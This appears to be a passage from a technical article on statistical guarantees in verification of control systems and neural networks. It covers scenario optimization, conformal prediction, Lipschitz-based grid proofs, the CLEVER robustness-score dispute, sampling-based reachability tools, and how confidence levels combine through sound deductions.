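| Duffing oscillator | holdout, 1,500 to fit and 1,500 to test | 0.018 | 10–15 seconds |
| Duffing oscillator | wait-and-judge | 0.035 | 22 minutes |
| Quadrotor | holdout, 1,000 to fit and 2,000 to test | 0.019 | 35–50 seconds |
| Quadrotor | wait-and-judge | 0.051 | 5.5 hours |

The holdout figures are slightly optimistic because they come from the best of nine ways to split the data. Holdout's advantage doesn't depend on that choice, though, since it gave a smaller ε than wait-and-judge on both systems with 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 samples for fitting. It does badly only at extreme splits. With 2,990 samples for fitting and 10 for testing, ε was 0.874, and at such a small β ten tests can't give a smaller ε even if all ten succeed.

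A valid guarantee can still allow too many failures. Dietrich and colleagues also fitted a reachable tube to a simple linear system, and 138 of 1,500 test trajectories (9.2 percent) left it at some point. This was within the guaranteed limit of 14.4 percent, but either rate would be too high for an aircraft.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction usually delivers statement 4. It starts from a score for each of n calibration runs, such as the distance between a predicted and an actual position, with larger scores meaning larger errors. To bound the score of a fresh run with probability 1 − α, sort the n scores and take the one at rank

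p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give a short proof. If the fresh run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. It therefore lands among the p lowest with probability at least p/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Nothing in the proof requires a good predictor. A bad one just produces large scores and a loose bound.

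The rank p must not exceed n, or the bound is infinite. This requires n ≥ (1 − α)/α, so 19 calibration runs are enough for α = 0.05. Taking the largest of the 300 queries' answers means p = 300. The answer to a new query exceeds that largest answer with probability at most 1/301, or about 0.33 percent.

The 0.33 percent figure is smaller than the 1 percent obtained from the same data, but it is an average over all the sets of 300 queries the engineer might have drawn. In about 37 percent of those sets, the largest answer leaves more than 0.33 percent of the interval above it.

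### How far the average can mislead

The gap matters more with less data. With 60 calibration runs and α = 0.05, the rank is ⌈61 × 0.95⌉ = 58, so the bound is the third-largest score. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the distribution of the true coverage, meaning the share of all future runs that respect the bound once the calibration data is fixed. For scores without ties, it is a Beta(n + 1 − l, l) distribution with l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋, which here is Beta(58, 3). Its mean is 58/61, or 95.1 percent, which meets the 95 percent guarantee. But the coverage is below 95 percent in about 42 percent of calibrations, and below 90 percent in about 5 percent.

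Suppose a manufacturer calibrates once, using the 60 runs, and installs the resulting bound in 10,000 drones. If the bound's true coverage is 89 percent, flying more missions won't raise the average to 95 percent, because the average in statement 4 is also taken over calibrations the manufacturer never carried out. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also warns that average coverage does not ensure, with high probability, good coverage for one data set. More calibration data reduces the problem. For α = 0.1, Angelopoulos and Bates find that 1,000 points typically put the true coverage between 88 and 92 percent, and they consider that enough for most purposes.

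The manufacturer could also have asked for statement 3 from the start. The largest of the 60 scores covers at least 95 percent of future runs with confidence 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95.4 percent. Changing the rank from 58 to 60 therefore turns a guarantee of 95 percent coverage on average into a guarantee of at least 95 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence, but it also loosens the bound.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) derives the exact condition for choosing the rank and a simpler, cruder one. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues presents the simpler one, which replaces 1 − α in the rank formula with 1 − α + √(ln(1/β)/(2n)). For 95 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence, the simpler condition requires more than 600 calibration runs to return a finite bound, while the exact condition requires 59.

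O'Sullivan and colleagues showed that the conformal bound is a scenario problem with one adjustable number, in which the engineer discards the r largest scores and keeps the largest remaining one. The violation probability then has a mean of exactly (r + 1)/(n + 1), and the chance that it exceeds ε is exactly Bin(r, n, ε). Statements 3 and 4 thus describe the tail and the mean of the same distribution. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026), which extends the method to several adjustable numbers, also presents the two bounds as complements.

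In these formulas, the engineer must fix r before seeing the scores. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) take a set of states that a neural network has classified as safe, simulate trajectories from many of them, count the k unsafe ones, and use k as the number of discarded samples. O'Sullivan and colleagues object that this sets the number after the scores are seen. Their criticism of the proof is fair, but the result still holds. Lin and Bansal fix the set before sampling begins, so the holdout argument applies and gives the same formula with k counted afterwards.

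### What the distribution means

Every ε and α refers to a distribution over initial states. Many reachability problems specify only a set, so the analyst adds a distribution to sample from. Dietrich and colleagues take the uniform distribution over the initial set, and Salamati and colleagues "assign" one to the state set. SAVER requires the user to supply one.

If the uniform distribution is chosen only for convenience, P(U) ≤ 0.01 limits the unsafe starts to 1 percent of the initial set's volume, but they may make up much more than 1 percent of the starts in operation. If no region is more than K times as likely in operation as under the uniform distribution, the violation probability in operation is at most K·ε. K grows quickly with the number of state variables. Suppose the quadrotor in Dietrich and colleagues' test always starts in the middle half of the range of each of its six variables.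 That region is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6 percent, of the initial set. The guarantee allows violations on 1.9 percent of the set, so it would still hold even if every real flight ended outside the estimated set.

Even a "uniform" distribution depends on which variable is drawn uniformly. Suppose a vehicle's starting speed can be anything from 0 to 1 and it is unsafe below 0.1. If we draw the speed uniformly, 10 percent of starts are unsafe. If we draw the kinetic energy uniformly over the same set of starts, only 1 percent are unsafe, because energy grows with the square of speed.

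The overall failure rate can also be low even when one group of starts always fails. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of prediction sets that have 90 percent coverage because they are always right for 90 percent of people and always wrong for the other 10 percent. One can calibrate separately for each known group, but not for each individual case. Vovk proved that a method that guarantees a fixed coverage for every input, with no assumptions about the distribution, would usually have to return infinitely wide intervals. In a deterministic loop, each start is either safe or unsafe, so a rate can't describe an individual start.

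*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, notes that probabilistic guarantees may miss rare events and that they rely on input distributions that may not hold in practice. The second weakness is harder to notice from a paper's results, because experiments usually draw their test starts from the same convenient distribution as the calibration starts. Such a test can confirm the mathematics without showing that the distribution was the right one. Anyone stating a guarantee should therefore name the distribution and say whether it describes operation or was only a way to generate samples.

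### What the confidence level refers to

The confidence level describes how reliable the procedure is, not the probability that the particular system being tested is safe. Salamati and colleagues explain that if one runs their algorithm many times on different data sets, it gives wrong results in at most a fraction β of the runs.

Suppose a workshop receives 1,000 learned components, each of which exceeds 0.4 on 1.1 percent of the interval. The workshop queries each one at 300 random points and certifies it as "below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence" if no output exceeds 0.4. A component passes with probability 0.989³⁰⁰, or about 3.6 percent, so about 36 components get certificates, all of them false. The procedure still meets its 95 percent confidence level, because it makes a false statement about fewer than 5 percent of the components and no statement about the rest.

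The probability that a particular certificate is true depends on what fraction of the components arriving at the workshop are bad. If half of the 1,000 components never exceed 0.4, about 500 good ones and 18 bad ones pass, so about 97 percent of the certificates are true. An engineer who wants to say "this system is probably safe" needs an estimate, made before the test, of how common bad systems are. None of the three sampling methods provides one.

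The word "confidence" adds to the confusion. In conformal prediction, "confidence level" commonly means 1 − α, the single probability in statement 4. Lin and Bansal use "confidence" for both numbers in statement 3. In one example with three cars that must avoid each other, they found 731 unsafe starts among 3,684,118. With β = 0.1, this shows that at least 99.979 percent of the set is safe, and the graph's caption calls both this percentage and the 90 percent from 1 − β "confidence". Because the set is fixed, its safe fraction is a fixed but unknown number and only the sample is random, yet they also write that the safe fraction follows a beta distribution.

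### Whether a tiny β can be ignored

Lin and Bansal set β = 10⁻¹⁶ in their main experiments and argue that 1 − β is then close enough to 1 to ignore in practice. If they are right, statement 3 effectively has only one probability, and a reader can treat "at most a fraction ε of starts is unsafe" as a fact.

The argument is good as far as it goes, because making β very small takes relatively few extra samples. With no failures, the required number of samples is about ln(1/β)/ε, and the logarithm grows very slowly as β shrinks. Showing that the violation probability is below 1 percent takes 299 failure-free samples at β = 0.05 and 3,666 at β = 10⁻¹⁶. About twelve times as many samples therefore reduce the chance of an unrepresentative sample from one in twenty to one in ten thousand trillion.

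β covers only the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. It does not cover the chance that the samples were not independent, that the simulator has a bug, or that the initial states came from the wrong distribution. Given how often mature verification tools have returned false proofs, any of these is far more likely than 10⁻¹⁶. A tiny β therefore makes bad luck in sampling negligible but does not reduce the other risks, which a claim of "99.99999999999999 percent confidence" makes it easy to overlook.

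The argument does not apply to ε. A team collects its data once, so it runs the risk β of misleading data only once, but ε applies every time the system starts. Lin and Bansal aim for ε = 10⁻⁴, which they describe as 99.990 percent safety. If the true failure rate is that high, the chance of at least one unsafe start in 10,000 independent starts is 63 percent. Writing the rate as a percentage of safety also makes changes look small. In one comparison, they accept what they call a small decrease in safety, from 99.999 to 99.974 percent, in return for a much larger certified region. This decrease raises the permitted failure rate 26-fold, from 0.001 to 0.026 percent.

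The number of trials needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, so making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many trials. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below ε = 10⁻⁹, an engineer needs ln(20)/10⁻⁹, or about 3 billion, trials without a failure. At one trial per second, that would take 95 years. A cluster that simulates a thousand trials per second could finish in five weeks, but the result would apply only to the simulator. A single failure would also raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion trials.

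## When sampling can support a claim about every state

A claim about every state requires some knowledge of e beyond its sampled values. The usual choice is a Lipschitz constant, because it limits how much e can increase between samples.

### A grid and a known constant

Suppose somebody has proved that 2 is a Lipschitz constant for e. The engineer queries e at 21 evenly spaced points, −1, −0.9, −0.8 and so on up to 1, and the largest |e| is 0.4. Every x in the interval lies within 0.05 of some grid point g, so

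|e(x)| ≤ |e(g)| + 2·|x − g| ≤ 0.4 + 2·0.05 = 0.5.

This is the bound required for the two-line proof, so 21 queries establish with certainty that the system is safe from every starting state. Without the constant, 300 random queries supported only a claim about 99 percent of the interval.

Random queries also work if the constant is known. With probability about 99.9 percent, every point of the interval will be within 0.05 of at least one of 300 uniform queries. Before drawing them, the engineer can claim the bound only with 99.9 percent confidence. Afterwards, the engineer can measure the gaps between the queries and, if they are small enough, state the bound without a confidence level.

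The number of queries depends on the Lipschitz constant, and even more on the number of state variables. Any Lipschitz constant for the spiked e is at least 400, so the same margin of 0.1 would take at least 4,001 evenly spaced points, several of which would land on the spike. If each of d variables ranges over [−1, 1], a grid with a spacing of 0.1 has 21ᵈ points, which is about 86 million for six variables and 7 quadrillion for twelve.

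### What it costs to remove a probability

An engineer might hope to avoid this cost by starting from a claim about most states and adding a safety margin that covers the rest. Dietrich and colleagues show how large that margin has to be. Let h(x) measure how badly a start x violates the safety condition, with positive values meaning a violation. Suppose the starts fill a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, h has Lipschitz constant L, and h is positive on only a fraction ε of the ball. Their lemma states that h can still reach

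L·ε^(1/d).

The proof constructs such a function, the cone h(x) = δ − L·‖x‖, which peaks at height δ at the center. It is positive only within distance δ/L of the center, and this smaller ball fills a fraction (δ/L)ᵈ of the whole ball. Setting this fraction equal to ε gives δ = L·ε^(1/d).

For L = 1 and ε = 0.001, the peak is 0.03 in two dimensions, 0.32 in six and 0.56 in twelve. In twelve dimensions, a ball with 0.56 times the original radius contains only a thousandth of the original volume, so a violation can be large while affecting few starting states. These figures are minimum margins, because a cone centered on the edge of the ball, with more than half of its base outside, can rise higher for the same ε.

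The required number of failure-free samples grows like 1/ε, so reducing the margin to γ in d dimensions takes at least about (L/γ)ᵈ samples. With L = 1 and γ = 0.1, that is a hundred samples in two dimensions, a million in six and a trillion in twelve.

Dietrich and colleagues then compare this with what they call "sample and cover", which is the grid proof in d dimensions. It also takes about (L/γ)ᵈ queries, but it removes both ε and β. A known theorem in optimization shows that no method using only queries and a Lipschitz constant can use fewer queries in general. They conclude that removing one layer of probability takes about as many queries as removing both, and that doing either is rarely worthwhile when a sampling guarantee is acceptable.

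An engineer who knows nothing about h except L needs on the order of (L/γ)ᵈ queries, but further knowledge can greatly reduce that number. With a bound on the second derivatives, the engineer can interpolate between grid points with an error that shrinks with the square of the spacing, so roughly the square root of the number of points is enough. If the worst state always comes from a start on the edge of the initial set, the engineer has to cover only the edge, which has one dimension fewer. A controller that pulls trajectories together can make L small. If L is no larger than γ, a single query at the center of the ball is enough in any number of dimensions.

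The exponential growth is therefore not inevitable. The other half of the argument is stronger, because each of these facts helps a fixed grid as much as random sampling. If engineers can choose the starts and know enough to claim "every start, with confidence 1 − β", they can usually use a grid instead and make the claim without a confidence level.

### When the constant is only an estimate

A Lipschitz constant that is larger than necessary is still valid but requires extra queries, while one that is too small invalidates the proof. If a network's weights are available, software can compute a valid constant. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) notes that a loose one is easy to obtain, but tight ones are harder. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) compared LipMIP,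 an exact method, with LipSDP, which computes an upper bound. On networks with 64 neurons per layer and a limit of 60 seconds, LipMIP could handle three hidden layers and LipSDP could handle nine.

Nazarov and colleagues instead propose computing the network's slope at many sampled inputs and keeping the steepest. This method handled eleven layers in the same time. They note that the result is a lower bound, because no observed slope can exceed the true constant. On one digit classifier, LipSDP's value was more than four times the steepest sampled slope. They take this as a sign of how loose LipSDP is, but they had no exact value for that network, so some of the gap may come from steeper slopes that the sampling missed.

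Using a lower bound as the Lipschitz constant can make a safety proof wrong. If the 300 queries miss the spike in the one-line system, they also miss its steep sides, so if e is flat everywhere else, every observed slope is zero. An engineer who used zero as the Lipschitz constant would wrongly conclude that |e| never exceeds 0.4. The queries would not reveal the error, and doubling the estimate for safety would still give zero.

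One can use extreme-value theory to extrapolate beyond the steepest observed slope, but the resulting estimate, like PT-LiRPA's intervals, has no error bound for a finite sample.

### The dispute over CLEVER

CLEVER, a robustness score for image classifiers, led to an early argument about this problem. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, began with a sound theorem. Let g be the winning class's lead over another class, and let L be a Lipschitz constant for g at all images within distance R of the original image x₀. Then no change to the image smaller than

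min(g(x₀)/L, R)

can make the other class win. To find L, CLEVER draws batches of random images near x₀ and records the steepest slope of g in each batch. It then fits a distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima, and uses that end as L. Since L is in the denominator, underestimating it makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

The score scaled to large image networks that verifiers of the time could not handle. Weng and colleagues called it an estimate of a lower bound, but also said it was well supported by their theory of formal guarantees.

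Three months later, Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a rounding step in front of a fragile network that snaps each pixel value to one of a few hundred levels. The output doesn't change between levels, so the slope at random samples is almost surely zero and CLEVER treats the network as constant. The network is still fragile, because a slightly larger change moves pixels to the next level.

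A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so this first version violates CLEVER's assumptions. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz. Narrowing the ramps reduces the chance that any sample lands on one, just as narrowing the spike in e does. He added that computer rounding can accidentally have a similar effect, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

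*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a reply that October from Weng and several others on the original team, argued that the score is a tool for designers, who know when a network contains a rounding step and can use the slopes of the network behind it. The paper tested this on a 121-layer network with 100 images. When the competing class was the runner-up, the average score fell from 0.142 without any added step to 0.102 with coarser colors and 0.115 with image compression, so neither step made CLEVER report more robustness.

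The reply concluded that these results "remedy the concerns". They do for rounding steps that the designer knows about, but not for a steep region that training has produced somewhere inside the network, because nobody knows to correct for it. The reply also derived a second formula from a bound on the second derivatives, but it estimated that bound by sampling too, so Goodfellow's main objection still applied.

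Engineers kept using the CLEVER score. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual for a software library, includes it and accurately describes it as an estimate. Such an estimate can be useful for comparing networks, but it cannot supply the L in a proof about every input.

### Three methods for reachable sets

The same question arises when a method uses samples to enclose the states of a moving system. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2021) draws a padded boundary around sampled end states. *DRYVR* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2017) learns from simulations how quickly trajectories can separate. *GoTube* (Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) surrounds the trajectories with a sequence of balls. The last column of the table gives the strongest claim that each method's reasoning supports.

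| Method | What the user must know | What it estimates from samples | What it may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded convex hull | a Lipschitz constant, and that the edge of the reachable set comes from the edge of the initial set | nothing the padding depends on | every start, with confidence 1 − β |
| DryVR | which trajectories each mode can produce, through a simulator | how fast trajectories separate | most pairs of trajectories; most starts only after a further test |
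| GoTube | the equations of motion | how abruptly the local stretching changes | at best, most starts |

#### Padded convex hulls

Lew and colleagues draw M random starts, run each one to the time of interest, and take the convex hull of the end states, which is the smallest convex set containing them. They then extend this hull by a distance r in every direction. Let L be a Lipschitz constant for the map from a start to its end state. Their proof covers the edge of the initial set with N balls of radius r/(2L). If every ball contains a sample, every edge start is within r/L of a sample, so its end state is within r of a sampled one and lies inside the padded hull. If each ball catches a given sample with probability at least q, the chance that some ball stays empty is at most

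N·(1 − q)ᴹ.

This chance is β, and the resulting guarantee holds for all starting states at once. In an example with two state variables and a small neural controller, Lew and colleagues calculate that 1,400 random starts on the edge of the initial set are enough for r = 0.02, L = 1 and β = 10⁻⁴. This figure is consistent with a square initial set with sides of 0.5. In that case 100 balls cover the edge, and each sample has a 1 percent chance of landing in any given ball, so the chance that some ball contains no sample is at most 100·0.99¹⁴⁰⁰, which is just below 10⁻⁴.

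On that square, 50 evenly spaced starts would put every edge point within 0.02 of a start. With the same L and padding, the enclosure would then be certain. The fixed grid gives a stronger claim with far fewer runs, which supports Dietrich and colleagues' view that there is little middle ground.

The condition on the edges also needs a proof. In the one-line system, let e(x) = 0.4·(1 − x²). The two edge starts, −1 and 1, move to −0.5 and 0.5, but the start 0.625 moves to about 0.56. Sampling only the edge would miss that point unless the padding is large enough. An engineer who cannot prove the condition can cover the whole initial set instead, but this adds one dimension to the set being sampled and so requires more samples. Without a Lipschitz constant, Lew and colleagues prove only that the hull converges to the right set as the number of samples grows without limit.

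#### DryVR

DryVR handles systems such as cars, for which engineers have a simulator but no usable equations. It relies on a discrepancy function, which bounds the distance between two trajectories at time t and shrinks to zero as their starts approach each other. Fan, Qi and Mitra (2017), in *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning*, explain how to use one that is already known:

1. Cover the initial set with small balls and simulate from the center of each.
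2. Widen each simulated trajectory by the discrepancy function, so that it contains every trajectory starting in the ball.
3. Discard a ball if its widened trajectory avoids the unsafe states, and otherwise split it and repeat.

This is the grid proof applied to trajectories, and it is sound. A Lipschitz constant L for the equations of motion always gives a discrepancy function, ‖x − x′‖·e^(Lt), but the bound is often useless. With L = 1, it grows 22,000-fold in ten time units.

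DryVR instead learns a function of the form ‖x − x′‖·K·e^(ct). For pairs of simulated trajectories, it computes at each time the logarithm of the factor by which the distance between them has grown. It then fits a line, c·t + ln K, that lies above all these values and is as low as possible at the end of the period.

Fan and colleagues state that k ≥ ln(1/β)/ε random points are enough for the line to fail on less than a fraction ε of all points, with confidence 1 − β. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, k is 300. Their proof assumes the line was fixed before the points were drawn, but the method fits the line's two parameters to those points. With 300 points, the confidence is therefore only 80 percent, and 95 percent requires 473 points, as with the separate upper and lower limits on e. The points must also be independent. DryVR typically uses 10 to 20 trajectories. Twenty trajectories form 190 pairs,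 each with at least a hundred time points, but pairs that share a trajectory are not independent.

The tests are better evidence than the formula. Fan and colleagues tested each learned function on 1,000 new simulated trajectories. Functions learned from more than 10 trajectories held at 96 percent of the test points, and those learned from more than 20 held at more than 99.9 percent.

The paper's introduction nevertheless describes the learned function as working "with high probability for all trajectories". Neither the formula nor the tests justify the word "all". The soundness theorem, however, is worded correctly, because it applies only if the learned functions are true discrepancy functions.

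A guarantee for most pairs does not even imply one for most starts. A function that fails for very few pairs could still fail for almost every pair involving one start. If DryVR simulates from that start, the widened trajectory may miss most of the trajectories that start in the ball around it. Applying the holdout method to the finished tube would avoid this problem.

#### GoTube

GoTube applies to continuous-time systems with known differential equations, including those with neural controllers. Trajectories that start on the surface of the initial ball always stay on the surface of the reachable set, so GoTube samples starting points only from the initial ball's surface. At each time step, it finds the largest distance between a sampled trajectory and the one that started at the center, then multiplies that distance by a factor such as 1.1 to get the radius of the enclosing ball.

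To justify the radius, GoTube draws a cap around each sampled start such that no trajectory starting inside the cap should go beyond that radius. The cap's size depends on how much the system stretches distances at the sampled start, which GoTube computes, and on how sharply this stretching can change nearby, which it estimates by applying extreme-value theory to random pairs of points. It samples until the caps cover enough of the surface.

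GoTube computes each ball from trajectories that begin at the original starting states, so over-approximation errors do not build up from step to step. On a cart-pole problem with a neural controller, GoTube produced a narrow tube for 10 seconds, while the four other tools in the test failed. Gruenbacher and colleagues write that the enclosure "includes all executions" at the chosen confidence level.

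Their theorems, however, concern the largest distance among m points in the initial ball. If those points are random, the theorems cover most starts. They would cover every start if the points could be any in the ball, since one of them could then be the worst start. The proof doesn't support this stronger reading, because its limit on the change in stretching is a quantile, a value that the largest change among random pairs stays below with a chosen probability. The largest change over the whole ball may be far above that limit, since random samples could miss a narrow region of abrupt stretching.

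The scenario approach is a simpler calculation that gives a firmer result from the same kind of data. In one experiment, GoTube used 20,000 samples to enclose a model car's motion at a stated confidence of 99 percent. If that many samples are independent and uniform, the scenario approach shows with 99 percent confidence that, for any single time step, at most 0.023 percent of starts on the surface go beyond the largest sampled distance. It needs no caps, extreme-value fit or extra 10 percent on the radius, but its result covers most starts rather than all of them.

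## How confidence levels combine with sound deductions

A sampled result is rarely the claim an engineer wants to make. For example, 300 random queries and a proven Lipschitz constant of 2 supported the bound |e| ≤ 0.5 on the whole interval with 99.9 percent confidence, but the engineer wants to show that the loop never leaves [−1, 1]. The two-line proof derives this from the bound without reducing the confidence.

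### What a sound step does to a confidence level

Call the bound on e A and the safety claim B. Because A implies B, B is true in every data collection in which A is true. Therefore

Pr_D(B is true) ≥ Pr_D(A is true) ≥ 1 − β.

By this rule, called monotonicity, the safety claim also has 99.9 percent confidence. The proof uses the same bound at infinitely many time steps, so its β counts only once.

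The figure 1 − β is a lower limit, because B can be true when A is false. For example, if e(x) = −0.8·x, the bound of 0.5 fails but the loop is safe.

The exact form of A also carries over to B. Suppose A is the weaker statement that, with 95 percent confidence, |e| exceeds 0.4 on fewer than 1 percent of states. Then, with 95 percent confidence, more than 99 percent of uniformly drawn starts land in [−0.9, 0.9] after one step. No proof from A can cover the remaining starts, because a system with the spiked e satisfies A and still leaves the safe interval from the start 0.9. Readers can check any published deduction by looking for a system that satisfies the premise as worded but violates the conclusion.

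### Several sampled premises

Suppose a proof about a drone relies on three sampled bounds, for wind, sensor error and controller error, each with β = 0.01. The conclusion can be false only if at least one bound is false. By the union bound, the chance of this is at most 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01, so the conclusion holds with at least 97 percent confidence.

The union bound does not require independence, so the combined confidence is at least 97 percent even if all three bounds come from the same test flights. If the bounds were independent, the confidence would be 0.99³, or 97.03 percent, which is almost the same. Independence matters more when there are many premises. For 100 premises at β = 0.01 each, it would give 37 percent confidence, while the union bound gives no guarantee.

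The philosopher Ernest Adams studied the same arithmetic in logic. He and Levine define the uncertainty of a proposition as the probability that it is false. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. Patrick Suppes first proved this in 1966, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013). The theorem applies to confidence levels if we take probabilities over repeated data collections. β is then the largest uncertainty a sampled premise can have.

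Adams also showed that the limit is the best possible in general. If the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them, some assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox is an example. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the statement that a given ticket will lose has an uncertainty of only 0.001. Together, the 1,000 such statements imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

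The sum can be smaller when the proof needs only one of several premises. Suppose the drone proof needs a wind bound with β = 0.01 and either of two sensor bounds, each with β = 0.02. The total is then 0.03 rather than 0.05, because the probability that both sensor bounds fail is at most 0.02. Adams's refined theorem covers such cases by giving each of the two alternatives half weight and any unnecessary premise zero weight.

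Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, apply the union bound to a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible distances to the obstacle into n bins and count how often the network detects the obstacle in each.
2. Compute a confidence interval for the detection probability in each bin, allowing each interval an error chance of β/n.
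3. Widen each interval to allow for changes in the detection probability within the bin.
4. Use a model checker, a program that calculates the lowest and highest probability of stopping in time that the intervals permit.

The last step is sound, so its result is correct if all n intervals are correct, which by the union bound happens with confidence 1 − β. Using more bins leaves each with less data and a smaller error allowance, which widens the intervals from step 2, while using fewer bins requires more widening in step 3.

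In a driving simulator, the car crashed in 330 of 500 braking runs. For every bin width tested, the computed range contained the observed safety rate and its statistical margin. The range from an earlier method that puts the raw detection rates into the model never contained them.

The result also depends on two assumptions that the sum does not account for. Cleaveland and colleagues calculate the widening from a curve fitted to the data and assume it is large enough. The confidence intervals also require independent trials, but the 181,000 detection results come from only 500 runs. Each 5-meter bin contains eight or nine results from each run, taken moments apart. If neighboring results tend to agree, the intervals are too narrow, and dividing β among the bins does not correct this.

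### Adding ε and β separately

Many sampled premises have both a maximum failure rate and a confidence level. Suppose a drone's controller bound fails on at most 1 percent of starts, with 95 percent confidence, and its sensor bound fails on at most 2 percent, with 99 percent confidence. With at least 94 percent confidence, both statements are true, so one or both bounds fail on at most 3 percent of starts. If a sound proof shows that the drone is safe whenever both bounds hold, then at least 97 percent of starts are safe, with at least 94 percent confidence.

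In general, premises with levels (ε₁, β₁) and (ε₂, β₂) give a conclusion with levels (ε₁ + ε₂, β₁ + β₂). The sum ε₁ + ε₂ is meaningful only if both values refer to the same distribution, so a share of the initial set's volume cannot be added to a share of recorded flights.

The four numbers add up to 9 percent, so "91 percent safe" is correct as an average over data collections and starts. But this single figure doesn't show how much of the 9 percent comes from ε, the share of starts that may fail, and how much comes from β, the chance that the data were misleading and any number of starts could be unsafe.

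### Splitting a joint probability

The loop itself can also be random, for instance because of gusts of wind. Sampling may then show that the next step is unsafe with probability at most α when a state and a gust are drawn together. An operator may instead want to know how many states are reliably safe. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) use Markov's inequality to answer this question in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*.

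Let p(x) be the probability that a random gust makes the next step from state x unsafe. The average of p(x) over all states is the joint probability, which is at most α. If p(x) were at least c on more than a fraction α/c of the states, those states alone would push the average above α. Therefore

P(p(x) ≥ c) ≤ α/c.

For α = 0.0025 and c = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.05, so at least 95 percent of states are safe at the next step with probability at least 95 percent. The inequality holds for every data set, so β stays the same, and the engineer may choose c after seeing the data. For the same α, at least 75 percent of states are also safe with probability at least 99 percent.

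Getting α down to 0.0025 takes many samples. Wu and colleagues look for a barrier certificate. If it has m adjustable coefficients, their scenario bound requires

N ≥ (2/α)·(ln(1/β) + m + 1).

With four coefficients and β = 10⁻⁶, this is 15,053 samples for α = 0.0025, compared with 753 for α = 0.05.

The split also loses information. If 5 percent of states always fail and the others fail 5 percent of the time, the statement with two 95 percent figures is still true, but the joint violation probability is 0.0975, which is 39 times the original 0.0025. The joint figure is therefore worth reporting too.

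If a simulator can restart from the same state, an engineer can test each state against several gusts. In their second method, Wu and colleagues test 3,764 states against 45 gusts each and show that the chance of any violation is at most 0.01 for a fresh state and 45 fresh gusts. By Markov's inequality, this chance exceeds 0.2 for at most about 5 percent of states. Wu and colleagues then use a general bound on averages to conclude that the other states are safe with probability at least 95 percent. A direct calculation gives a stronger result, because a state that withstands 45 independent gusts with probability 0.8 withstands a single gust with probability 0.8^(1/45), or 99.5 percent.

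### Testing again until something passes

So far, each sampled claim has come from a single test, but engineers often test a component, adjust it and test it again. Suppose an engineer wants to certify that a component exceeds 0.4 on less than 1 percent of the interval. A component that exceeds it on exactly 1 percent passes 459 random queries with probability 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 0.01, so a single test has β = 0.01. After each failure, the engineer retrains the component and repeats the test with fresh queries. If 20 successive versions all exceed 0.4 on exactly 1 percent of the interval, there is about an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) that at least one passes and the engineer publishes a false certificate with a stated confidence of 99 percent.

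Fresh queries make each test valid by itself, but each test adds another chance of error. To keep the total chance of error within 0.01, the engineer can divide it equally among the 20 rounds. Each round then has β = 0.0005 and needs 757 queries. If the number of rounds isn't known in advance, round k can have β = 0.01/(k(k + 1)), because these values never add up to more than 0.01. Round 20 then needs 1,060 queries.

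If the engineer fixes all 20 candidates before drawing any queries, she can test them all on the same 757 queries, because the union bound does not require independent tests. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so choosing among a million candidates takes 1,833 queries.

| Candidates | Queries | Chance of a false certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 in succession, β = 0.01 for each | 459 fresh queries per candidate | up to 18% |
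| 20 in succession, β = 0.0005 for each | 757 fresh queries per candidate | at most 1% |
| 20 fixed in advance | 757 in total | at most 1% |
| 1,000,000 fixed in advance | 1,833 in total | at most 1% |

Sharing queries between candidates is not valid if the queries influence the candidates. An engineer could see which queries failed and correct the component only at those points. The new version would pass the same test even if it were bad everywhere else. Sharing is still valid if the engineer learns only that a version failed and testing stops at the first pass, because the engineer could then have chosen the whole sequence of versions in advance.

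When β is small, selecting the best of several results reduces confidence only slightly. Dietrich and colleagues' holdout results came from the best of nine splits at β = 10⁻⁹, and the nine failure probabilities add up to only 9·10⁻⁹.

When a computer searches a continuous family of certificates, nobody can list the candidates. A bound that is uniform over the family limits the chance that any member passes every sample while violating its condition too often. Wu and colleagues use a bound based on the VC dimension v, the largest number of points that the family can divide into two groups in every possible way. It requires

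N ≥ (5/α)·(ln(4/β) + v·ln(40/α)).

For the certificate with four coefficients, v is 5, and the formula requires about 127,000 samples instead of 15,053. But the formula also covers non-convex searches, including some that use neural networks as certificates.

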